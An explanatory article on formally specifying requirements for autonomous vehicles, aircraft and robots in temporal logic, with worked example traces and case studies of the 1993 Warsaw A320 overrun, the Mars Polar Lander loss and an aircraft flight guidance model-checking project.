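# Formal specification of requirements for autonomous aircraft, robots and vehicles

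## What a formal requirement is and who has to agree on it

Formal specification is the practice of stating what a system must do in a language with mathematical rules, so that each statement has exactly one meaning. Engineers use it for software and hardware whose failure can kill people or lose a spacecraft, and increasingly for aircraft, robots and road vehicles that act without a human at the controls. They usually start with a requirement, a statement of what the system must do, most often written as an English sentence containing "shall", such as "When an obstacle is detected, the vehicle shall stop within two seconds." They then formalise the requirement by rewriting it as a formula. A computer can search a design for behaviour that breaks the formula, check thousands of simulated drives against it, or check the vehicle against it on the road.

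Formal specification needs domain experts, who know the system and its surroundings, and formal methods specialists, who know how to state properties in logic and check them with mathematical tools. The domain expert may be a control engineer, a pilot, a roboticist or a traffic lawyer. Few people have both kinds of expertise, so a formula can end up meaning something other than what was intended by whoever wrote the requirement. Even extensive checking can miss this kind of translation error, because the tools check the formula, not whether it matches the intention.

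### From the customer's purpose to the software

Requirements come in layers. *Technical Requirements Definition*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, starts from stakeholders' expectations of a mission and a description of how they will operate it. Engineers turn these into "shall" statements, with one "shall" per sentence, and record the reason for each beside it. The chapter's example is a thrust vector controller, the device that swivels a rocket engine to steer. The top-level requirement is that the device shall provide control about the pitch and yaw axes. One layer down, it shall swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees, at no more than 5 degrees per second, with a force of 40,000 pounds, each figure with its own tolerance. Anyone on the project can judge the top-level requirement, but judging whether 5 degrees per second is fast enough takes someone with a model of the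 rocket.

Requirements at each level have to connect with those at the next. NASA's software engineering handbook warns that a design will miss its objectives if a requirement isn't carried down to a lower level, and that a low-level requirement not derived from a higher one is unjustified overdesign.

Moving from system requirements to software requirements changes the vocabulary as well as the detail. Lempia and Miller (2009) describe this step with a "four-variable model" in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, written at the avionics company Rockwell Collins for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Monitored variables are quantities in the world that the system watches, such as altitude, and controlled variables are quantities it changes. Software has no direct access to either, so it reads input variables and writes output variables, which hardware connects to the world.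 For example, an altitude between −20 and 2,500 feet may reach the software as a binary number packed into certain bits of a message on a data bus. The software's value for altitude is always a little late and a little inaccurate, so Lempia and Miller ask engineers to state the permitted delay and inaccuracy for every input and output.

The handbook's running example is a thermostat for an infant incubator. One requirement is to turn the heat on when the temperature is less than the lower limit. Another is to leave the heat as it was when the temperature is between the limits, inclusive. If "less than" in the first requirement were changed to "less than or equal to", the two requirements would conflict at exactly the lower limit. The example also shows how to justify a number in a requirement. The heater must respond within six seconds because a closed incubator warms or cools by at most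 1°F a minute, so in six seconds the temperature changes by no more than 0.1°F, the accuracy the handbook requires of the sensor. The two seconds in the stopping requirement have no such justification yet.

Systems engineers usually write the upper layers of requirements, and software engineers derive the lower ones. For autonomous systems, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a week-long workshop of 30 participants, recommends also involving regulators, lawyers, standards bodies and the people the machine affects. It recommends bringing in machine-learning experts early, since others often misjudge what a learned component can do.

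### Traces and the operators about time

A temporal logic is a logic with operators about time. Its formulas are true or false of a trace, a record of the values of a system's variables at successive moments. The smallest formulas are atomic propositions, such as "the vehicle has stopped", which are true or false at each moment. The ordinary connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas from them. "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false.

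Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds four operators for describing the future, each with a counterpart for describing the past.

| Operator | Symbol | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| always | G p | p holds now and at every later moment |
| eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later moment |
| next | X p | p holds at the following moment |
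| until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every moment before that |
| historically | H p | p holds now and held at every earlier moment |
| once | O p | p holds now or held at some earlier moment |
| previous | Y p | p held at the moment just before |
| since | p S q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held ever since |

In LTL, "eventually" includes the present moment, which the English word does not suggest. LTL also orders events without measuring the time between them, so "the vehicle eventually stops" is true of a vehicle that stops next year. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits. F[0,2] p means that p holds at some moment between now and two seconds from now, and G[0,2] p means that p holds throughout that span. Signal temporal logic (STL) also allows conditions on real-valued signals, such as "speed < 0.1 metres per second". Such conditions are useful even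 for defining "stopped", because a wheel sensor rarely reads exactly zero and somebody has to choose a threshold.

Pnueli's original logic is defined over infinite traces, but recordings of real machines are finite, so researchers also use versions for finite traces. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) and *Tempus fugit* (2026), a game that teaches temporal logic, both use such versions. With a finite trace, someone has to decide how to treat a deadline that falls after the recording ends.

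### One requirement on three traces

A specialist would probably write the stopping requirement as

G(obstacle → F[0,2] stopped)

The innermost part of the formula means that the vehicle stops within two seconds from now. The next part requires this only if there is an obstacle now, and the outermost part requires the whole condition to hold at every moment. The traces below have one reading per second, so the formula can be evaluated by hand by checking that each reading with an obstacle has a stop in that reading or either of the next two.

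| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A: obstacle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Trace A: stopped | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace B: obstacle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Trace B: stopped | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace C: obstacle | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Trace C: stopped | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |

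In trace A the obstacle appears at second 1 and the vehicle stands still from second 3. The window for second 1 covers seconds 1 to 3 and contains a stop. The windows for seconds 2, 3 and 4 also contain a stop. At the other moments there is no obstacle, so the arrow is true by default. The trace therefore satisfies the formula.

Trace B differs by one second. The window for second 1 contains no stop, and one failure is enough to make "always" false. The windows for seconds 2, 3 and 4 all contain a stop, so the requirement fails only at second 1, when the obstacle first appeared.

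Trace C satisfies the formula even though the vehicle drives on with the obstacle still in front of it. The vehicle stops at second 3, drives on at second 4, and stops again at second 6. The windows for seconds 1, 2 and 3 contain the first stop, and those for seconds 4, 5 and 6 contain the second. A vehicle could creep forward for two readings out of every three until it touched the obstacle without ever breaking the requirement as written, which is not what the engineers who wrote the English sentence meant to allow.

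A drive with no obstacle also satisfies the formula, because the implication is true at every moment. The formula is then vacuously satisfied, meaning that it is true only because the situation it covers never arose.

### What the English left open

"When an obstacle is detected" can be a trigger condition, which demands a response only at the moment it becomes true, or a holding condition, which demands a response at every moment at which it is true. The formula above takes it as a holding condition. The trigger version uses the "previous" operator to pick out the moment of change:

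G((obstacle ∧ ¬Y obstacle) → F[0,2] stopped)

If trace C lacked its second stop, the trigger version would accept it, since the obstacle became visible only once, at second 1, and the vehicle stopped at second 3. The holding version would reject it, because from second 4 there is an obstacle and no further stop. The trigger reading probably suits a warning chime and the holding reading probably suits a brake, but "when" can mean either. Some tools fix the meaning by convention. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA tool that uses a restricted English called FRETish, in which a condition counts from the point where it becomes true.

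Nor does the sentence fix how long the vehicle must stay stopped. One repair is a duration: F[0,2] G[0,5] stopped asks for a stop that begins within two seconds and lasts five. Another ties the stop to the obstacle, "stopped until the obstacle has gone", and this is harder to get right than it looks. The plain "until" operator requires the obstacle to go at some point, so a vehicle that halts in front of a brick wall and waits there for ever would break the formula. Logicians have a "weak until" (W) for such cases, which drops that demand:

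G(obstacle → F[0,2] (stopped W ¬obstacle))

This formula rejects trace C and accepts trace A, but it has a flaw too. If the sensor loses the obstacle for a single reading at second 2, ¬obstacle becomes true and the duty that arose at second 1 lapses. When the obstacle reappears at second 3, the vehicle gets another two seconds, so the deadline moves from second 3 to second 5. Whether this matters depends on how often the sensor drops a reading, which the logician has to learn from the roboticist.

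A two-second deadline could start when a pedestrian steps into the road, when the camera captures the image, or when the perception software sets the variable "obstacle" to true. These are different times on Lempia and Miller's account of inputs and outputs. If sensing takes half a second, a vehicle that responds within two seconds of the variable being set can still respond more than two seconds after the pedestrian stepped out. The unit of time also matters, because some versions of the logic count steps of a program and others count real time. In a controller that runs 50 times a second, [0,2] counted in steps is a deadline of 0.04 seconds.

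### Three ways of using the formula

A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible behaviour of a model satisfies a formula. The model is usually a set of states, such as driving, braking or stopped with an obstacle present or absent, and rules for moving between them. The program combines the negated formula with the model and searches for a trace that the model allows and the requirement forbids. If it finds one, the engineers get a counterexample like trace B, with the value of every variable at each moment. If the search covers all the possibilities and finds none, the model satisfies the formula in every case, including cases that nobody thought to test. This result applies to the vehicle only as far as the model represents it accurately. If the engineers forgot to let obstacles appear in the model, for example, the stopping formula passes vacuously.

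In simulation testing, engineers run the vehicle's software, or a detailed imitation of it, in a simulated world and record a trace of each run. A program then evaluates the formula on each trace, as in the hand calculation above. This method can handle physics and software too complicated for a model checker, but it covers only the simulated runs. Some tools score how narrowly each run passed and use the scores to search for worse ones.

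A runtime monitor checks the formula while the system is operating. It sees the past and the present, so at second 1 it cannot know whether the vehicle will stop by second 3. It has to answer "not yet known" and wait, or use the past operators. The stopping formula has an equivalent that looks backward, apart from deadlines still open when a recording ends:

G(O[2,2] obstacle → O[0,2] stopped)

The monitor checks that if there was an obstacle exactly two seconds ago, the vehicle has stopped at some moment since. On trace B it raises its alarm at second 3, the earliest moment when the violation is certain. Monitors can also expose problems that simulation misses. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formalised requirements. Its developers injected faults and the monitors caught them, and the work on physical hardware revealed limitations in requirements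 that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) read 181 papers in full for *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, a survey of work from 2007 to 2024. They counted 130 papers that used model checking and 24 that used runtime verification, the research name for monitoring. Temporal logic was the most common way to state properties, with 90 papers, and its probabilistic variants added 21 more.

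### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets the stated requirement, from validation, which checks whether that requirement is the right one. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* describes verification as proving that the product meets each "shall" statement, and validation as checking whether it does its job in the intended environment for its users.

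The stopping requirement can pass verification and fail validation in several ways. A vehicle that hits the obstacle after one second and comes to rest against it meets the requirement to stop within two seconds, because the requirement doesn't specify a distance. At 108 kilometres per hour, even very hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, takes 3.75 seconds to stop a vehicle, so no car could comply. NASA's chapter on requirements has reviewers ask whether each one is feasible. That question would catch the second problem, but a proof about the formula would not.

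Formalisation also requires comparing the formula with the sentence, which neither question covers as engineers usually pose them. The model checker compares the model with the formula, and the stakeholders compare the sentence with their wishes. If the sentence is right and the formula is wrong, the proof can be sound and still concern a requirement that nobody has, which is how Trace C got through.

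Tools can catch part of this without any information about what people intended. Rozier's invited-talk paper *Specification* (2016) lists the checks that specialists run on formulas before using them. One looks for formulas that no trace can satisfy. The model checker returns a counterexample to such a formula whatever the engineers do to the model, so they may keep trying to fix a design that has nothing wrong with it. Another looks for vacuity. A stronger check tests whether a set of requirements is realisable, meaning that some system could satisfy it whatever its inputs. Suppose a second requirement forbids the vehicle ever to stop on a level crossing. Many traces satisfy both requirements, but together they are unrealisable, because an obstacle may appear when the vehicle is on the rails and cannot clear them in two seconds, and it must then break one of them. None of these checks would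 flag trace C, because a formula that permits stop-and-go creeping is consistent.

### Who can judge the formula

A driving engineer will reject trace C at once, but she may well approve G(obstacle → F[0,2] stopped), since it looks like the sentence she wrote. The specialist can see that the formula admits trace C, but he does not know whether a momentary stop is acceptable for this vehicle, how often its sensor flickers, or where the two seconds came from. Each can judge only half of the translation, and both halves need checking. A trace is about the only thing that both can read with confidence, which is why so many of the remedies produce examples.

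Rozier's paper is the usual origin of the claim that formal methods get stuck at specification, which it calls "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in the verification and validation of autonomous systems. Her main evidence is the time people spend preparing inputs for verification. In a model-checking study of an automated air traffic control design, preparation took over 100 hours and the computer's checks took less than 10. A larger follow-on study took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 pairs of model and formulas, which the computer then verified in about five minutes each, some 135 hours in all. She also reported that some critical systems at NASA never had what specialists would call a formal set of requirements, that some acquired one only at the testing stage, and that the written requirements that did exist could mix design, behaviour and legal justification. Finding faults late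 is expensive, and by the estimates she cites, engineers introduce 70% of faults in early design but find only 3.5% of them before integration and testing.

The hours are weaker than the argument they are used to support, because they include time spent building models as well as writing formulas, compare human time with machine time, and come from one line of air traffic research. Rozier's answer to the first point is that automatic synthesis, which builds a model from a formula, may eventually take over the modelling but would still need a correct formula to start from. That part of the argument does not depend on the hours.

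Ten years later, the tools have changed more than the complaint. Azaiez and colleagues found only six papers in which formal specification was the sole formal method. That count doesn't measure how hard the other researchers found it to write their formulas, but it shows that nearly all of this research needs a correct formula before its main work begins. Farrell and colleagues also note that most verification efforts involve a specification, and they still list eliciting requirements from many kinds of stakeholder as an open challenge.

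Language models can now draft the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which tests off-the-shelf models at this task, still describes good formal specifications as generally needing substantial expertise, partly because English sentences leave their timing assumptions unstated. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that existing methods check whether a generated formula is well formed but give little help in deciding whether it keeps the intent of the original text. The driving engineer and the logician therefore still have to agree on what the formulas mean, and they have more of them to read.

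## Software that followed its requirements: the Warsaw A320 and the Mars Polar Lander

In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and in December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared while descending to Mars. Investigators found that the software in both had followed its written requirements. Neither development team had stated those requirements in temporal logic, but they are short enough to write as formulas, and a checker would have found that the software satisfied them.

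### Nine seconds on a wet runway

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed in heavy rain as a storm front crossed the airport. An A320 slows down on the runway using wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers direct engine exhaust forwards. Opening the spoilers or reversers in the air could cause a crash, so the aircraft's computers lock both until sensors indicate a landing.

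The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions under which the aircraft's spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes operate. Once the pilot has selected the spoilers, they extend if the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gear legs bear at least 6,300 kilograms each, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots. The thrust reversers need both struts compressed, regardless of wheel speed. The wheel brakes work once the wheels on both legs turn faster than 0.8 times a reference speed calculated by the brake computer, though elsewhere the report gives the threshold as 72 knots.

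The control tower had reported wind from the right. The pilot banked right to counter it, so the right wheels touched down first. The commission reconstructed the rest from the flight recorder.

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Pilot sets reverser levers to full |
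| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main leg registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,783 | 72 | End of runway |

The pilot had been pressing the brake pedals since the right wheels touched, but the wheel brakes took effect only about four seconds after the left landing gear registered contact.

The two struts together had to bear 12.6 tonnes, about a fifth of the aircraft's 58.9-tonne weight. At touchdown the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried most of the weight, and the struts bore enough only when its airspeed had fallen to 136 knots. Wheel speed could also have triggered the spoilers, but the tyres were probably aquaplaning from the start, and a tyre riding on a film of water may turn too slowly.

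When the left strut compressed, 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway remained. The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire, and the commander and a passenger died. It had 2,030 metres of runway left at first contact, and at its later average deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared it could have stopped in roughly 1,800. Prompt spoilers and reversers might therefore have kept it on the runway, but nobody can be sure, because the margin is only about 230 metres and tyres grip poorly while the wings carry the weight.

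The Main Commission gave the cause as "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" and treated the braking logic as something that had affected those actions. The crew heard three warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The manual had no corrected landing distances for that extra speed. Meanwhile the wind had swung behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, against a limit of 10. A cockpit display showed the tailwind, but they continued the landing. They had also switched off the weather radar, which could have shown them the front. The pilot flying was a captain on a check flight after 90 days without flying, and the commission thought the captain checking him had given him too much independence. It also listed water on the runway, worn tyres, late wind data in the tower and the embankment.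 It recommended that Airbus study emergency controls to bypass the lock, which the crew could not override.

### The formula and the runway

In the two-line rule for the spoilers, the symbol ↔ means "exactly when", and "spoilers" is true when the computers command the spoilers to extend.

sensed = (load_left ≥ 6300 ∧ load_right ≥ 6300) ∨ (wheels_left > 72 ∧ wheels_right > 72)

G(spoilers ↔ (selected ∧ sensed))

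For the first nine seconds at Warsaw, "sensed" was false and the computers gave no command, so the two sides of the formula matched. From the ninth second both were true, so the formula holds throughout the landing. A model checker would have found no counterexample in software that implemented the rule, and a runtime monitor on board would have raised no alarm.

The British computer scientist Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains this by separating the machine, which is the computer with its software, from the environment, which is the part of the world where people want the machine to have an effect. The two meet only in what they share, such as a sensor's state or a switch that the software can throw. A requirement, R, is a condition that somebody wants to hold in the environment. A specification, S, is a condition on the shared part alone, so a programmer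 can implement it without knowing anything else about the world. Connecting S to R requires environment assertions, E, which describe how the world behaves whatever the machine does. Jackson writes this as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that R follows logically from E and S together.

His example is a lift that must stop level with a floor. The software cannot observe the car's position directly, but it can read a sensor that switches on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and it can switch off the motor. If the car always coasts a further 8 inches, it stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake lets it coast 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor, even though the software still meets its specification.

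At Warsaw the people who designed and flew the aircraft wanted two things from the spoilers, and each depended on a different assumption.

| Requirement | Assumption about the world |
|---|---|
| Never open in the air: G(spoilers → landed) | G(sensed → landed) |
| Open after landing: G((selected ∧ landed) → spoilers) | G(landed → sensed) |

On flight 2904, the assumption behind "never open in the air" held, but the one behind "open after landing" was false for nine seconds, if "landed" means the aircraft is down on the runway. Lowering the 6,300-kilogram threshold would make the second assumption more likely to hold and the first less likely, since a light bounce could then release the spoilers. Formal logic can show this trade-off, but choosing the number requires knowing how an A320 settles on its wheels.

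The word "landed" is also imprecise. The A320's right wheels and nose wheel were on the runway while its wings still held up most of its weight. The crew believed they had landed, which the commission called a false impression. Jackson asks engineers to write a designation for each basic term, an informal rule for recognising what the term refers to in the world. He cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator was connected to the current in the valve's electromagnet, and nobody had designated "shut" as a fact about the valve itself.

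The rule in the pilots' manual was even looser. Peter Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, rewrote the manual's description of the brakes as diagrams that translate directly into a temporal logic. The passage on ground spoilers gives the condition for extending them after landing as "at MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear), with no figure for the load. Ladkin also found that the manual confused events, such as a pilot pulling a lever, with states, such as the lever being up. This is the difference between a trigger condition and a holding condition. He advised listing every variable and adding a separate "sensed" version of any that stands for something outside the computer. An engineer who has both "landed" and "sensed-landed" then has to write down when the two can differ.

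Axel van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* also distinguishes among these assumptions, which can be laws of nature, hypotheses that usually hold, or expectations about how people will behave. Software cannot enforce such expectations, so they may need a written procedure. "Pilots touch down at close to normal speed" is an expectation. At Warsaw, it conflicted with Lufthansa's windshear procedure, which instructed crews to keep the extra speed until the last moments before landing. Stating the expectation formally might have exposed the conflict if somebody had then compared it with the airline's manual.

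### A sentence that did not reach the programmers

The Mars Polar Lander was to descend by parachute and then on rocket engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown to keep the lander from tipping over. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a few milliseconds.

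After the loss, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a special review board. In the software chapter of its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board compared the requirements for the whole system with those that the programmers at Lockheed Martin, the contractor, worked from.

| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
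| Sample the sensors 100 times a second, starting before entry into the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40 metres) | No counterpart |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that appears to have failed | When touchdown detection is enabled, mark a sensor as bad if it reads "touchdown" twice running |
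| Treat two successive touchdown readings from one sensor as touchdown | Generate the landing event from two successive touchdown readings of any good sensor |

The missing sentence, "the use of the touchdown sensor data shall not begin until 12 meters", was the protection against false signals, but it did not mention them. The sampling rule included its reason, and its substance reached the software document. The altitude rule beside it gave no reason, so anyone who copied the list had little indication of what would go wrong without it. One clause about the unfolding legs, recorded with the rule as NASA's handbook asks, would have been enough to explain it.

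The software stored an indicator for each leg and set it to true after two touchdown readings in a row. At 40 metres it checked each sensor and marked it as failed if it was reading "touchdown" at that moment. The false signal had ended about a minute earlier, so the sensor passed, but its indicator was still true. The engines would have shut down at once, while the lander was falling at 13 metres per second, and it would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second. Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line of code that resets the indicator before each check.

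For one leg, let "twice" be true when the sensor has just read "touchdown" for the second time running, and "good" when the software has not marked the sensor as failed. A specialist working from the software document could write

G(shutdown → (good ∧ O twice))

so that the engines stop only if a good sensor has at some time given two touchdown readings in a row. With the lost sentence restored, and "low" meaning that both readings came from 40 metres or below, the formula becomes

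G(shutdown → (good ∧ O(twice ∧ low)))

| | Legs unfold, 1,500 m | About a minute later, 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| twice | yes | no |
| low | no | yes |
| good | yes | yes |
| shutdown | no | yes |

At 40 metres, "O twice" is true because of the readings at 1,500 metres, so this trace satisfies the shorter formula and a checker would pass the software. The longer formula is false at that moment because the sensor never read "touchdown" twice while the lander was low.

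A specialist could also have formalised the software document as G(shutdown → (good ∧ twice)), which requires the two readings at the moment of shutdown and rejects the trace too. The English called for a landing event "based on two consecutive reads", which fits either version. Anyone formalising it would have had to choose between them, and a careful person would have asked how old the readings were allowed to be.

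### Why the cause is only probable

The lander sent no data during its descent because the project had left out the necessary equipment to save money. JPL's board called this choice defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme. Without data, the board could not rule out other explanations. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a statement to Congress reproduced by SpaceNews, lists seven failures that the board found plausible, including a landing site that the lander could not survive and a heatshield damaged by a micrometeoroid.

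The software fault is established, but its part in the loss is a strong inference from tests. Engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and the false signals lasted between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds. With one reading every 10 milliseconds, a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two touchdown readings in a row, and a signal of between 10 and 20 milliseconds sometimes does. One leg would have stopped the engines in the first test, and two legs in the second. The board therefore had little doubt about the cause, assuming the lander was still healthy when its engines started. *Testimony of Thomas Young*, given on behalf of a separate assessment team, also describes early shutdown as almost certain if the lander got that far.

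### What writing down the assumptions could have caught

The mission required the engines to run until the lander was on the ground, G(shutdown → landed). No software can guarantee that without an assumption about the sensors. With the 40-metre rule, the assumption is that during the last 40 metres, long after the legs have finished moving, a sensor gives two touchdown readings in a row only on real contact. Without the rule, the same assumption has to hold from before entry into the atmosphere, and the project's own engineers had evidence against it from a leg test on 16 June 1997, which showed false touchdown signals. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line without knowing about these signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not present. If the reviewers had sent him the sentence "a sensor reads touchdown only when its leg is on the ground",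 he would probably have rejected it.

A model checker could have found the fault without him if the modeller had let the sensors read anything at any time. Among its first cases, it would have tried two touchdown readings at 1,500 metres, and the formula with the altitude rule would have failed. But modellers often restrict inputs to what they consider realistic. If the modeller had allowed only working sensors and sensors stuck permanently on, the software would have satisfied even the stronger formula, because it handles both correctly. JPL's board found the same gap in the project's testing, where engineers had tried a stuck sensor, seen the software ignore it, and gained confidence as a result.

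Blackburn, Busser and colleagues (2002) later modelled the requirements of the touchdown software, and tests generated automatically from the model exposed the fault. This is good evidence that such methods can find the fault, but weaker evidence that a team would have found it in 1997, because the board had published a full account two years before the paper and anyone building the model knew that false signals mattered. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss* (2001), an entry in the agency's lessons-learned system, places the remedy earlier in the process, requiring engineers to write hardware quirks, including spurious signals, into the software requirements and test for them.

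Two groups came close to finding the fault before the landing. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired because of an error in a drawing. After technicians corrected the wiring, they pushed on the footpads and saw a signal, but nobody repeated the unfolding. In the weeks before the landing, a group of more than 50 senior JPL specialists listed a premature touchdown signal among the ways the mission could fail, but Lockheed Martin's description of the design and its testing satisfied them. The fault was discovered after the loss, when a test engineer working on the 2001 lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines cut out.

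Formal methods would not have supplied the conversations that were missing on the Mars Polar Lander project. JPL's review board reported that the project had about half the budget of the previous Mars lander, that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, and that many key technical areas had only one person. A specialist formalising the software document in those conditions would have needed to know that it was incomplete and to find somebody with time to answer a question about the lander's legs. At Warsaw, even a complete set of assumptions would not have changed the 18-knot tailwind or the crew's decision to land.

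## Aircraft flight guidance: 281 English requirements put to a model checker

The touchdown rules of the A320 and the Mars Polar Lander were written as formulas only in hindsight. In the early 2000s, Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center tried formalising one aircraft system's requirements before any flight software existed. They wrote several hundred requirements in English, built a model that engineers could operate, and translated the requirements into formulas. Miller, Tribble and Heimdahl (2003) first described the work in *Proving the Shalls*, and Miller, Tribble and colleagues published a longer journal version under the same title in 2006.

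### What the mode logic decides

A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and tilt with what the crew wants, and calculates the pitch and roll needed to reduce the difference. The pilots' main display shows this guidance as cues, known as the flight director, which they can follow by hand. If the autopilot is on, it moves the control surfaces itself.

The mode logic determines which goal the system pursues at any moment. Heading Select, for example, steers towards a heading the crew has chosen, and Roll Hold, the default, keeps the wings at a fixed bank angle. These are lateral modes, while vertical modes control climb and descent. Some modes can wait in an "armed" state. Altitude Select stays armed during a climb and becomes active as the aircraft nears the chosen altitude.

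*Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2003) sets out the rules that the mode logic enforces. Two lateral modes or two vertical modes must never be active together, because the autopilot would receive conflicting commands. If the autopilot or the flight director is on, one lateral mode and one vertical mode must be active. Vertical approach mode normally becomes active only after lateral approach mode, so that the aircraft is lined up with the runway before it follows the descent path. The system has two identical sides, left and right. Usually one is active and the other copies it as a backup.

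### Tables that pilots could read

The project needed a notation precise enough for a model checker and acceptable to avionics engineers. Aviation had already produced several. The Software Cost Reduction method (SCR), which uses tables, began as a way to specify the software requirements of the A-7, an American attack aircraft. *Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes the A-7 specification as a notable exception because most others mixed requirements with software design.

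Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, developed a notation called the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML) while specifying TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The TCAS II document combined English with pseudocode and had gone through six extensive revisions since 1983. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began writing a conventional English specification while the Irvine group wrote a formal one as an experiment. The committee later abandoned its own version and adopted the formal one as the official specification. Pilots, airlines, manufacturers and Federal Aviation Administration officials reviewed the formal specification as it was being written, and people who knew little or nothing about computers found errors in it.

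RSML presents complicated conditions as tables. The table below, from the flight guidance model, gives the condition for leaving Roll Hold mode. T means true, F means false and * means the value doesn't matter.

| Leave Roll Hold if | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Another lateral mode has just become active | T | * |
| The modes are switched on | * | F |

The condition is true when everything in at least one column holds. A specialist would write it as "another_mode_activated ∨ ¬modes_on". A two-line table has little advantage over this formula, but a pilot can still check a table with ten lines and five columns one case at a time.

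The rules that connected the tables caused more trouble. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, a 1996 study by Anderson, Beame and colleagues that translated part of the TCAS II specification for a model checker, describes them. A change of state needed both a triggering event and a true table. It could then generate another event, which might trigger further changes, until no more followed. Leaving out one event could therefore block a change whose table was true, and reviewers could approve every table without noticing. Miller and colleagues report that explicit events were the most common source of errors in the TCAS II work. The Minnesota group's version, RSML-e, removes them, so each variable takes its new value as soon as the conditions in its tables are known.

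### From sentences to a working model

The project team began with "shall" sentences in a commercial requirements database, because the industry already worked that way. They then wrote an RSML-e model by hand to behave as the sentences required. The model had 41 inputs, 16 small state machines, 122 named conditions and functions, and 29 outputs, and was about 160 pages long.

The model was executable, so the team connected it to a mock flight deck that included two guidance systems, the pilots' displays and the control panel. An engineer could press a button and see which mode came on without reading any logic. Building the model also led the team to revisit the English requirements. Some were wrong, but more were badly organised. Several combined the conditions for showing the flight director cues with those for showing the mode annunciations, the labels that tell pilots which modes are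 in use, so the team separated them.

Software from the Minnesota group then translated the model into the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. A second model written by hand might have behaved differently from the one the engineers had watched on the mock flight deck. The team made one simplification by hand, because a model checker has to consider every value of every input and a numerical altitude has too many. They replaced comparisons such as "the altitude is above the chosen altitude plus a margin" with true-or-false inputs, and let the checker try both values. This could cause false alarms about situations that cannot occur in flight, but it could not hide a violation of the rules they were checking.

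The last step before checking was to translate each sentence into a formula by hand. This usually took a few minutes per sentence, because the model's variables had names close to the English words.

### Two shapes of formula

The team wrote the formulas in computation tree logic (CTL), which describes all the futures that branch from a state, whereas LTL describes one trace at a time. AG p means that p holds in the current state and every state reachable from it. AX p means that p holds in every possible next state. For the simple formulas in this study, AG and AX amount to requiring the LTL operators G and X on every possible trace.

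Two shapes of formula covered nearly everything. One states a rule for every reachable state. If this side of the system is active, for example, the mode annunciations must be on exactly when this side's cues are showing, the other side's cues are showing, or the autopilot is on:

AG(active → (annunciations ↔ (cues ∨ other_cues ∨ autopilot)))

When this side is active with both sets of cues off and the autopilot on, the right-hand side of ↔ is true, so the annunciations must be on. If the pilot then switches the autopilot off, all three conditions are false and the annunciations must be off. When this side is the backup, the formula doesn't constrain the annunciations.

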